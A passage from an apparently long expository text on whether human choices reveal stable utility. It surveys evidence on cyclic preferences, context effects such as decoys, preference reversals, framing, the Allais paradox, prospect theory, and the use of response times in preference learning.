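| The person's preferences | A over B | B over C | C over A | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
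|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rankings, each a third of the time | 67% | 67% | 67% | Broken | Satisfied |
| A cycle 66% of the time, the reverse cycle otherwise | 66% | 66% | 66% | Broken | Satisfied |
| Always A, then B, then C, with some mistakes | 95% | 95% | 25% | Satisfied | Broken |

The person with two cycles passes the triangle inequality even though her preferences are never transitive. The person with one fixed ranking fails it because she makes a mistake 25 percent of the time when comparing A with C. The second case is less troubling, since she would have to err most often on the pair whose utilities are furthest apart.

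Birnbaum also doubted that people draw a new ranking for every question. In his own model, a person has one set of true preferences, cyclic or not, throughout a block of questions and makes random errors. Researchers can estimate the error rate by asking each question twice in the block. If a person errs with probability e, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so reversals in 18 percent of cases imply an error rate of 10 percent. At that rate, someone who truly ranks A above B above C would choose A over B, B over C and C over A about 8 percent of the time, because a single error is enough. If she answered all three questions twice, she would give that cycle both times less than 1 percent of the time, so random error is unlikely to explain repeated cycles.

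Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied this method to 100 people who chose among 11 sets of three gambles. In one set, each gamble had three equally likely prizes in pounds: X paid 15, 15 or 3, Y always paid 10, and Z paid 27, 5 or 5. X is likely to beat Y, Y to beat Z, and Z to beat X, so Butler and Pogrebna had expected people who pick the gamble more likely to win to choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Nobody showed this cycle in both rounds, but 26 people twice showed the opposite one, which regret theory predicts, choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z.

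Birnbaum estimated that 51 percent of the people truly had this opposite cycle for these gambles. The estimates for two other sets were 34 and 38 percent, and the average over all 11 sets was 18 percent. The 51 percent estimate is the least reliable, because the model fitted that set of gambles badly. But 26 identical repetitions out of 100 are hard to explain without some real cycles.

The dispute over Tversky's students has continued. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, used newer methods and found significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity for three of the eight students, and of the triangle inequality for two. For four of the six students whose majority choices formed a cycle, both a transitive and a cyclic model fitted acceptably. Twenty repetitions of each choice were too few for these tests to distinguish between the two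 models.

Because failing to reject transitivity is not the same as finding evidence for it, Ranyard and colleagues also used Bayes factors to compare how well each model predicted the data. A model with cycles in the majority choices did best for all six students. For three of them, there was also strong evidence against the triangle inequality. Earlier Bayesian analyses of four replications of Tversky's experiment had found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20 percent of participants, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter.

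The model of Ranyard and colleagues needs only two numbers per person. For the student who rarely chose a over e, the log-odds of taking the larger prize are

2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps between the gambles)

This gives 82 percent for neighboring gambles, 64 percent for gambles two steps apart, 40 percent for three and 20 percent for four. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds add up along the chain. At 1.54 per step, they would reach 6.16 between a and e, so the student should have chosen a more than 99 percent of the time.

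### Response times as a test

The option a person chooses more often is not always the one she prefers, because noise in her choices need not be symmetric. Many small disturbances in one direction and a few large ones in the other can lead her to choose her less preferred option more than half the time. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in a later version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, address this problem by using the speed of each answer. People usually answer quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent, and slow answers are more often mistakes.

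Their test checks whether a person chose x more often than y within every possible time limit. If so, her momentary preferences favored x at every level of strength. Her average preference must also favor x, whatever the shape of the noise, as long as the noise averages to zero. If the test shows that she prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no transitive utility function with this kind of noise can explain the data.

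Response times can help show whether a cycle in someone's choices reflects real preferences. In an existing experiment, two people chose repeatedly between pairs of three lotteries, and each person's majority choices formed a cycle. The first person's majorities were 55, 80 and 60 percent, but the response times did not confirm the last preference, so the case is inconclusive. The second person's majorities were 65, 90 and 60 percent. The response times confirmed all three preferences, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this cycle as real.

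Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two datasets, one with 60 people who made 960 choices each and one with 30 people who made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. They could use response times to determine every preference in about 21 percent of the possible cycles in the larger dataset and 54 percent in the smaller one. On average, 19 percent of each person's checkable cycles were real in the larger dataset and 14 percent in the smaller one. Multiplying these averages gives confirmed cycles as a share of all possible cycles, roughly 4 percent and 7 percent. The researchers treat their results as a lower bound because some of the cycles they couldn't check may also be real.

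A common pattern was the reverse of Tversky's cycle. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a much better chance for a much larger prize.

The approach of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues has two weak points, although they say it settles the debate. First, it assumes that response speed depends only on strength of preference. If the advisor with three meeting places always answered equally fast, whichever day it was, the test would indicate that her preferences form a cycle, although they never do. Second, it is open to sampling error. The theorem concerns a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but in the smaller dataset each pair came up only 20 times. Someone who chose by tossing a fair coin would pick a given option at least 12 times out of 20, a 60 percent majority, about a quarter of the time.

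### How common are cycles?

The share of people with cyclic preferences depends on what counts as a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues found cycles in one person out of 18 when counting only clear violations of the triangle inequality. Bayesian analyses of similar gambles put the share at about a quarter. Birnbaum's model gives an average of 18 percent for gambles that Butler and Pogrebna had designed to provoke cycles. The response-time rates are for cycles rather than people, so they can't be compared with these figures, but at least half the people in each dataset had some cycles that passed the response-time test.

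Pooled data can't show whether individuals' preferences contain cycles. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example with fruit snacks, M&M's and KitKats in which a group's pooled choices violate transitivity even though every member could be consistent.

How an experiment presents the options also matters. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity in three experiments, using the kind of analysis Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. People's choices were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to assess each option as a whole. This supports Tversky's idea that cycles come from comparing options attribute by attribute.

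Nearly all of these rates come from gambles that differ in small steps, and many of the experimenters chose the gambles because they expected cycles. The rates therefore probably overstate how often ordinary choices form cycles. A minority of people, perhaps as many as a quarter, seem to have stable cycles under such conditions. Most other people's choices are compatible with a transitive ranking at each moment, but the ranking sometimes changes from one moment to the next.

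## Does choice depend on the other options and on how the question is put?

A utility function assigns an option the same number regardless of what the other options are and how the question is put, but people's choices can depend on both. Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can change which of the others people choose. People can also prefer one of two bets when choosing between them, yet put a higher price on the other when pricing each.

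### Luce's axiom and the two buses

In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a model of choice from menus of any size. In his model, each option has a positive weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the menu. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, where an option's weight is e raised to the power of its score. Nora's scores of 2, 1 and 0 for flats A, B and C give weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so when all three are available she should choose A 66.5 percent of the time, B 24.5 percent and C 9 percent.

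Luce derived the weights from an axiom. The chance that Nora picks A from all three flats must equal the chance that her pick is either A or B (91 percent) times the chance that she picks A when only A and B are available (73.1 percent). As long as no choice is ever certain, this amounts to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between A and B don't depend on what else is offered. Here they are 2.72 to 1 with or without C. (Despite its name, the condition is unrelated to the independence axiom for lotteries.)

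Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, times and fare, and he doesn't care about color. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even. The odds between the two buses are also even, so he would take each option a third of the time, and would drive less often even though the new bus differs only in color. He would more plausibly keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, which makes the odds of the car against the red bus 2 to 1.

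Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music, and others later retold it with buses. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a text version in which the options are three guesses at a person's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". They argue that people's preferences among texts generally violate IIA, because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent.

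The commuter's choices between pairs would not reveal the problem, because he splits them evenly in all three pairs and equal scores fit that perfectly. But suppose the blue bus is ten cents cheaper. He now takes it over the red bus nearly every time, but still chooses the car about half the time against either bus. The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this, because it must give equal scores to two buses that do equally well against the car. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found the same pattern in people's votes between versions of one chatbot.

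The problem comes from assuming that the random disturbance to each option's utility is independent of the others. On a day when the commuter wants to read on the way to work, both buses become more appealing. A general random-utility model allows this. It assumes only that the person has some ranking of the options at each moment, that they pick the highest-ranked option available, and that the menu doesn't affect how often each ranking occurs. If the car ranks first half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, the model gives the sensible answer.

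### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Psychologists have focused on three context effects. The similarity effect, which Amos Tversky analyzed in 1972, is the bus problem with options that are similar but not identical. Suppose half of a shop's customers buy a light laptop with a short battery life and half buy a heavy one that runs all day. A second light laptop will take most of its sales from the first. Tversky proposed that people pick a feature, discard every option without it, and repeat until one is left. If half the customers start with weight, they discard the heavy laptop and divide between the two light ones, so each light laptop gets 25 percent of sales and the heavy one keeps 50 percent.

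In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect, in which adding an option makes a similar but better one more popular. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) describes an experiment in which people chose between a $503 television with a picture rated 8.0 out of 10 and a $350 television rated 5.5. A third of them chose the $350 set. When other people were also offered a $339 television rated 3.5, almost nobody chose it, but the share choosing the $350 set rose to 57 percent. Researchers call the $339 set the decoy, the $350 set the target and the $503 set the competitor. This decoy was $11 cheaper than the target, but in the standard case the decoy is no better than the target in any respect.

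The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, is the tendency to favor the middle option. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) illustrates it with cars. One costs $25,000 and gets 35 miles per gallon, and another costs $20,000 and gets 30. Adding a $30,000 car that gets 40 puts the $25,000 car in the middle, which should make it more popular relative to the $20,000 car. Adding a $15,000 car that gets 25 should have the opposite effect.

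### Why a decoy can defeat every random-utility model

All three effects break Luce's axiom, but a decoy that raises the target's own share is harder to reconcile with a single utility function. Frederick and colleagues offered one group a choice between a 73 percent chance of $12 and a 28 percent chance of $33, and 21 percent chose the $33 gamble. Another group could also choose a 28 percent chance of $30, which is plainly worse than the same chance of $33, and 37 percent of that group chose the $33 gamble.

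No random-utility model can produce that increase. Whenever someone picks the $33 gamble from all three, it is at the top of her ranking at that moment, so she would also have picked it from the original two. Adding an option can therefore lower the $33 gamble's share or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, a condition known as regularity. It holds however the random disturbances are related, even if everyone has a different utility function. Since the researchers assigned people to the two menus at random, the groups should have had the same mix of rankings, and the gap between 21 and 37 percent is too large to be due to chance. A model can fit this gap only if the ranking depends on the menu.

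Many experiments show a weaker effect, in which a decoy shifts the odds between the original options without raising either one's share. Suppose two options are each chosen 50 percent of the time, and adding a decoy changes the shares to 48 percent for the target, 40 percent for the competitor and 12 percent for the decoy. The odds between target and competitor have moved from even to 6 to 5, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A random-utility model could still fit, because neither option gained share.

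Katsimpokis and colleagues show how to test regularity even when nobody has chosen from the original pair, A and B. The test adds A's share when A has a decoy to B's share when B has one. Under regularity, neither option can get a larger share with its decoy than it would in the original pair. Since the shares in the original pair add up to 100 percent, the total in the test cannot exceed 100 percent. If A gets 56 percent with its decoy and B gets 52 percent with its own, the total is 108 percent and regularity fails.

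Katsimpokis and colleagues also found that many researchers had measured relative shares incorrectly, by pooling the counts from both menus. Suppose someone picks the target over the competitor 30 times to 20 on one menu and 10 times to 15 on the other. The target's shares are 60 and 40 percent, which average 50 percent, so there is no effect. Pooling gives 40 out of 75, or 53 percent, because the first menu contributes more choices. When they corrected this in four published studies, the attraction effect remained in all four, the compromise effect in two and the similarity effect in one. Three of the four also showed attraction under the stricter regularity test.

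Two meta-analyses found that relative shares change more reliably than absolute ones. *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (Heath and Chatterjee, 1995) found violations of IIA throughout, but violations of regularity only when the decoy favored the higher-quality brand. *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) combined 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found that all three effects robustly changed relative shares, while attraction and compromise had only weak effects on absolute shares. The evidence against Luce's axiom is therefore much stronger than the evidence against random utility in general.

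### Pictures, real goods and the replication dispute

Frederick and colleagues suspected that the attraction effect depended on giving people a small table of numbers. They ran some of their experiments twice, once showing every attribute as a number and once showing the chance of winning as a shaded disc or the picture quality as a photograph.

| Choice | Target's share with numbers, before and after the decoy | Target's share with pictures, before and after the decoy |
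|---|---|---|
| Gambles for $197 or $516 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

Across all their studies, a significant attraction effect appeared in four of five cases that used only numbers, in two of five that added a picture or description, and in none of 27 where people saw, tasted or touched at least one attribute. Some decoys seemed to hurt the target. When people could taste the drinks, 53 percent chose grape Kool-Aid over cherry, but 39 percent chose the normal grape when a watered-down grape was also offered, though that drop could be due to chance.

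Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect can occur only if people notice that the target beats the decoy, and that the decoy shouldn't be repulsive in itself. Lang (2026), who reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, accepts that some of the 2014 experiments failed these conditions. One used a moldy orange. The only decoy that significantly reduced the target's share was a bottled water called Duck Fart, which may have put people off spring water altogether. But the reply doesn't explain the results for gambles whose chances were shown on discs. Hardly anyone chose the worse gamble, so people evidently saw that it was worse, yet it didn't help the target. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) met both conditions in a later study of choices between films and found no effect.

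The largest recent experiment did find an attraction effect. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 2,293 people, whose plan a journal accepted before data collection. The experiment displayed choices in 24 ways, combining numbers or bar graphs, two table layouts and six orders of the options. People significantly favored the target over the competitor in 23 of these displays, and the difference in the last was in the same direction but not significant. The effect was weaker with bar graphs, and weakest when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. It was larger for paper towels and highlighters, which came from an earlier experiment with strong effects, than for products new to this study.

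These results are compatible with those of Frederick and colleagues. A bar graph is a picture, but it lets people compare lengths one attribute at a time, which a photograph of a hotel room doesn't. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2023) makes a similar distinction between visual attributes that people perceive as magnitudes, such as the volume of a bottle, and attributes such as color. Hasan and colleagues also measured the target's share relative to the competitor's, so their main result is evidence against IIA but doesn't establish that the target's own share rose.

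The effect seems to be small in real shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analyzed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They inferred which wines were available from other customers' purchases in the same store that day, and used ratings from a wine app to measure quality. When one of two popular wines was cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines, preference moved toward it by about 1 percent. Shops choose what to stock, so differences in local taste could explain some of this small shift.

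Real money also affects the results, but few experiments have used it. Castillo notes that only one of 52 marketing experiments in an earlier review used real incentives. In the studies that Lang collected, real payment strengthened the attraction effect in the one direct comparison. It weakened the compromise effect in two comparisons and made no difference in a third. The compromise effect also shrinks when people are allowed to buy nothing or know the product well. For the attraction effect, the findings on both of these conditions conflict.

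The effects don't occur together in everyone. In most of the data that Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalyzed, people with a strong attraction effect tended to have a strong compromise effect and a weak or reversed similarity effect. Applying the same correction for context to everyone would therefore make the predictions worse for some people.

### Choosing and pricing

The menu can stay the same and people's apparent preferences still change with the type of answer they have to give. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets such as these:

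- The safe bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50.

The safe bet and the long shot have almost identical average winnings, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

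In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the result would not survive proper economic incentives, but it did. People who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot 70 percent of the time when they played for real money, and 56 percent of the time when nothing was at stake. People who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 13 and 11 percent of the time, respectively. Carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern.

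A person's selling price for a bet is supposed to be the sum of money she values exactly as much as the bet. If it is, then someone who prices the long shot higher but chooses the safe bet has cyclic preferences. But her price may not match what the bet is worth to her. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990 by adding choices between each bet and a sum of money.

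Suppose Nora chooses the safe bet, but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5.50. The experimenter then offers her $4.50 in place of either bet. If she prefers the money to the safe bet but the long shot to the money, her choices form a cycle. If she prefers the money to the long shot, she overpriced the long shot. In the experiment, only 10 percent of the reversals were cycles. In about two thirds, the person had overpriced only the long shot. In the rest, the person had underpriced the safe bet, and sometimes overpriced the long shot too. The researchers argued that asking for a price in dollars makes people give too much weight to the dollar prize.

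### Framing

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing experiment, from 1981, people imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent chose certainty. A second group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose certainty, even though both groups had the same options, since 400 of the 600 die if 200 live.

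In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a clear effect, a little over half as large as the original.

The meaning of this framing effect is less settled, because "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will. On that reading, the first group's certain option was better than the second group's. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the wording specified exactly how many people would live or die. Chick, Reyna and Corbin removed the ambiguity in other ways in 2016 and still found an effect. How people interpreted the words may therefore explain part of the original gap, but probably not all of it.

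One could always make the utility function fit both groups by treating "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes with different utilities, but it would then predict nothing about choices under a third wording.

### Rewards that draw nearer

Suppose Nora would rather have €110 in thirteen months than €100 in twelve, but a year later takes the €100 at once instead of waiting a month for the €110. One common formula for this pattern, hyperbolic discounting, divides the value of a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. With D in months and k at 0.2, the distant rewards are worth

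100 / (1 + 0.2 × 12) = 29.4 and 110 / (1 + 0.2 × 13) = 30.6

so she prefers to wait. A year later the €100 is worth 100 and the €110 only 110 / 1.2 = 91.7. Under exponential discounting, where each month of delay reduces value by the same percentage, the ratio between the two rewards would never change and neither would her choice.

In a 1995 experiment by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein, 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both became shorter. But they were answering questions about different delays, which doesn't show that anyone would abandon an earlier plan as time passed. Yoram Halevy (2015) tested this by asking one group of people to choose in advance and again when the date arrived. At least half made the same choice both times. About half of those who didn't had treated near and distant delays alike when asked on a single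 day, so the pull of an immediate reward can't fully explain why they switched. Their tastes or circumstances may have changed.

Nora, like the advisor with three meeting places, may have a different utility function on different days rather than cyclic preferences. The loss comes from applying Monday's function to her choices a year later.

### Constructed preferences or a biased instrument?

Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a preference until somebody asks for one. They construct it while answering, using whatever the question makes easy to compare, so different questions produce different preferences. Alternatively, people may have stable preferences that questions measure badly. Plott defended a version of this view in 1996, suggesting that people discover their preferences through practice and real consequences.

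A single reversal fits either account, but the accounts differ on the effect of practice. If preferences are stable and people learn to report them, their answers to different questions should converge with practice. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that people who took part in repeated auctions for bets mostly stopped reversing. However, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden showed in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions tend to move toward the previous market price, so bidders may become consistent by copying the market, without learning anything about their own tastes.

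In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for goods such as wine and chocolates, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered 57 to 107 percent more than those with low numbers, though they ranked related goods sensibly, with the better wine above the worse one. The students seem to have formed their valuations when asked, since the digits carry no information about the wine. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects of this kind in 2012, so the original figures are a poor guide to how arbitrary valuations usually are.

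Each account is probably right about some choices. Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects wavered mostly on hard questions, and decoys had little effect when people could taste the drink. Construction seems to matter most when people choose between unfamiliar, closely matched options described by numbers. A stable ranking with some measurement error better explains choices where people know what they like.

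The biased-instrument account can be tested only if it limits the bias. If it allowed a separate correction for every menu, wording and date, stable preferences would fit any data. A fair test would estimate the utilities and one correction per type of question from some of a person's answers, and then predict the others. The account comes close to passing such a test in the 1990 study of bets, where most people's choices among bets and sums of money were consistent with one another and only their prices did not fit. But decoys and frames distort choices as well, so the study does not show that only pricing is biased.

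## Can choices show how much better one option is?

A person's choices may reveal a consistent ranking without revealing how much better one option is than another. The size of the difference matters whenever improving one thing makes another worse. If an AI developer can make medical answers more accurate only by making other answers less polished, the developer has to know which change matters more. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether choices contain this information.

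### The dispute over measurable utility

Many nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as a quantity of satisfaction. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. Vilfredo Pareto gave up on measuring utility, and most economists followed him in the 1930s. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could show that one person got more satisfaction from something than another did. Two years later, John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand without using amounts of utility, even for a single person.

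Their theory needs only the rate at which a person would trade one good for another. Suppose a new flat with 4 m² more space and a commute five minutes longer would leave Nora exactly as well off as her old flat. Any utility function that represents her preferences gives both flats the same number, and any renumbering that preserves the order keeps them equal. Her rate of exchange helps predict what she will rent, and the amounts of utility add nothing to the prediction.

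Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem brought back a cardinal utility function, measured by choices between gambles. On Nora's scale, where flat C is 0 and flat A is 1, flat B is 0.8. Two people could both put B at 0.8 for different reasons. One thinks moving from C to B is four times as great an improvement as moving from B to A, and is neutral about risk. The other thinks the two improvements are equal but dislikes risk, so he wants good odds of getting A before he gives up B. If they also agree about every other gamble, the theorem gives them the same utility function.

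Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility shared little more than a name with the older concept, because the two rest on different observations. Earlier economists had wanted to compare satisfactions, while von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted numbers that predict choices between gambles. William Baumol argued similarly in *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* (1958) that the function is meant to rank lotteries, so its scale can be cardinal without measuring how strongly someone prefers one option to another.

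John Harsanyi, by contrast, held that people take risks for something mainly because it is important to them, so their gambles are evidence of how much they want it. This is plausible for large differences, since someone who would risk everything she owns for a prize presumably wants it badly. But gambles alone don't separate how much a person wants something from her attitude to risk. Separating the two would take a second measurement that doesn't involve gambles.

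### Gambles and the Allais paradox

Measuring utility with gambles works only if people's choices satisfy the independence axiom. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate it.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 million for certain | 500 million (10%), 100 million (89%), nothing (1%) |
| Second choice | 100 million (11%), nothing (89%) | 500 million (10%), nothing (90%) |

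Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of 500 million be 1, and that of 100 million be v. Someone who prefers the certain 100 million must have

v > 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × v

so v is above 0.10/0.11, or about 0.909. Someone who prefers the riskier option in the second choice must have

0.10 × 1 > 0.11 × v

so v is below 0.909. No number is both, so no utility function fits the two choices. The reverse pattern, in which a person takes the riskier option first and the safer one second, is equally impossible to fit. The two choices differ only in what happens in 89 percent of cases, when both options pay 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. By the independence axiom, that shared outcome shouldn't matter.

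The share of people who show the Allais pattern depends heavily on the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalyzed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It is likely to appear when the prizes are huge and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the largest, and when experimenters describe each option as a simple list of probabilities. It is likely to reverse when the riskier option in the first choice has equal chances of the best and worst outcomes. Blavatskyy and colleagues compiled the figures below from experiments by Conlisk (1989), Huck and Müller (2012) and Baillon and colleagues (2016).

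| Experiment | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Conlisk: hypothetical millions, simple lists | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk: hypothetical millions, lotteries in three steps | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller: Dutch public, hypothetical millions | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller: Dutch public, small real prizes | 19% | 7% |
| Baillon and colleagues: small real prizes, nearly equal chances of best and worst | 3% | 56% |

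Expected utility predicts choices well in some experiments. When Huck and Müller offered students small real prizes, 92 percent made choices consistent with the theory. But the theory still fails in general, even though the Allais pattern depends on how the gambles are designed, because the reverse pattern violates it too. This dependence also makes the violations harder to correct for, since the correction would have to change direction from one design to another.

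Allais described another effect, in which people's preferences can reverse when the chances of winning shrink in the same proportion for both options. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, 80 percent of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65 percent preferred the 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory implies that a person who prefers the 3,000 option in the first choice will also prefer it in the second.

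Noise can produce part of such a shift. Dividing the chances by four divides the gap in expected utility by four. If the noise stays the same, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that someone who takes the safer option 80 percent of the time in the first pair will take it 59 percent of the time in the second. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) therefore count the effect only when most people choose the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, as they did in 1979. By this test, 41 percent of 143 earlier studies show the effect and 7 percent show its reverse. In newer data from McGranaghan and colleagues (2024), both figures are 10 percent.

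McGranaghan and colleagues had also asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that, under common assumptions about noise, a very wide range of average valuations is compatible with expected utility. Choices and valuations again lead to different conclusions, as they did for Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets.

### Prospect theory and the measured scale

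Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory changes expected utility in two ways. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. They also distort probabilities, giving small chances too much weight and treating the step from 99 percent to certainty as much more than one percentage point.

The formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to typical subjects in 1992 gives a 10 percent chance a weight of 0.186, an 11 percent chance 0.195 and a 99 percent chance 0.912. Suppose 100 million francs has a value of 0.8 and 500 million a value of 1. The riskier option in Allais's first choice offers a 10 percent chance of 500 million and a 99 percent chance of at least 100 million, so it is worth

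0.186 × 1 + (0.912 − 0.186) × 0.8 = 0.77

which is less than the 0.8 of the certain option. In the second choice, the riskier option is worth 0.186 and the safer one 0.195 × 0.8 = 0.156. The Allais pattern follows from a single set of values.

If people distort probabilities like this, the utility scale that an experimenter recovers depends on how she asks. Suppose she wants to place a new flat, E, on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. She asks Nora what chance of A, with C otherwise, would be as good as E. Nora says 86 percent, which puts E at 0.86. The experimenter then tries again with coin flips. Nora finds flat F as good as a coin flip between A and C, which puts F at 0.5, and E as good as a coin flip between A and F, which puts E at 0.75.

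An expected-utility maximizer would give the same number by both methods. Nora's answers fit the 1992 formula, which gives an 86 percent chance a weight of 0.66 and a 50 percent chance of the better prize a weight of 0.42. E is therefore worth 0.66 by the direct method. F is worth 0.42 by the coin flips, and E is worth 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.42, which is also 0.66.

Correcting for the weights can therefore make the methods agree. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker reported in 2007 that corrected utilities for money also agreed well with people's direct judgments of which differences between sums of money mattered more to them. That supports Harsanyi to some extent, because the judgments didn't involve gambles. But the correction needs a weighting formula, and people differ in how they weight probabilities. Sums of money are also easier to place on a scale than flats or answers to medical questions.

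### How often people choose

Another approach is to measure how reliably a person picks one option over another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option chosen 99 percent of the time has a utility 4.6 higher than the alternative, and one chosen 99.9 percent of the time has a utility 6.9 higher.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that how reliably people choose one option over another is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Suppose one pair of responses differs only by an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the model assigns them about the same difference in utility, even though fixing the spelling is trivial and accurate health information could save a life.

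Even if frequency did track importance, large gaps would be hard to measure. Picking the better option 99 percent of the time means one error in a hundred choices, and 99.9 percent means one in a thousand, so telling the two rates apart takes hundreds of repetitions. But preference datasets typically contain each pair of responses only once. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that when the reward function is a weighted sum of an option's features, the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

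The gaps in utility also depend on the formula that links utility to choice frequency. Nora's scores of 2, 1 and 0 for flats A, B and C imply the same choice frequencies as Luce's weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. If the scores are her utilities, the step from C to B is as large as the step from B to A. If the weights are her utilities, the step from B to A is almost three times as large as the step from C to B. More data on which flats she picks can't show which is right.

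Lopsided noise can even hide which option a person prefers. Suppose Nora's momentary utility for flat B is 1 higher than for flat D on 60 percent of occasions and 3 lower on the rest. She picks B more often, although her utility for D is 0.6 higher on average. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out that choices alone can't rule out such cases, because nobody can observe momentary utilities.

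### How fast people choose

As in the test for cycles, response times can help, because people usually answer faster when their preference is stronger. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options accumulates with random fluctuations until the balance reaches a threshold for one of them. A stronger preference usually brings the balance to the threshold sooner.

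Sawarni and colleagues use a simple version. If r is the difference in reward and the threshold is 1, a person picks the better option with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. The average decision time is tanh(r) / r, where tanh(r) rises from 0 and levels off at 1 as r grows.

| Difference in reward | Picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
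| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Between the last two rows, the choices barely change, but the average time halves. Choices and times together give the difference exactly. If each choice of the better option counts as 1 and each choice of the worse one as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is r.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that response times add the most information to choices when preferences are strong. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a system can't always learn a new person's tastes from a few examples of their choices alone. It can if it is also given response times and the person follows the drift-diffusion model.

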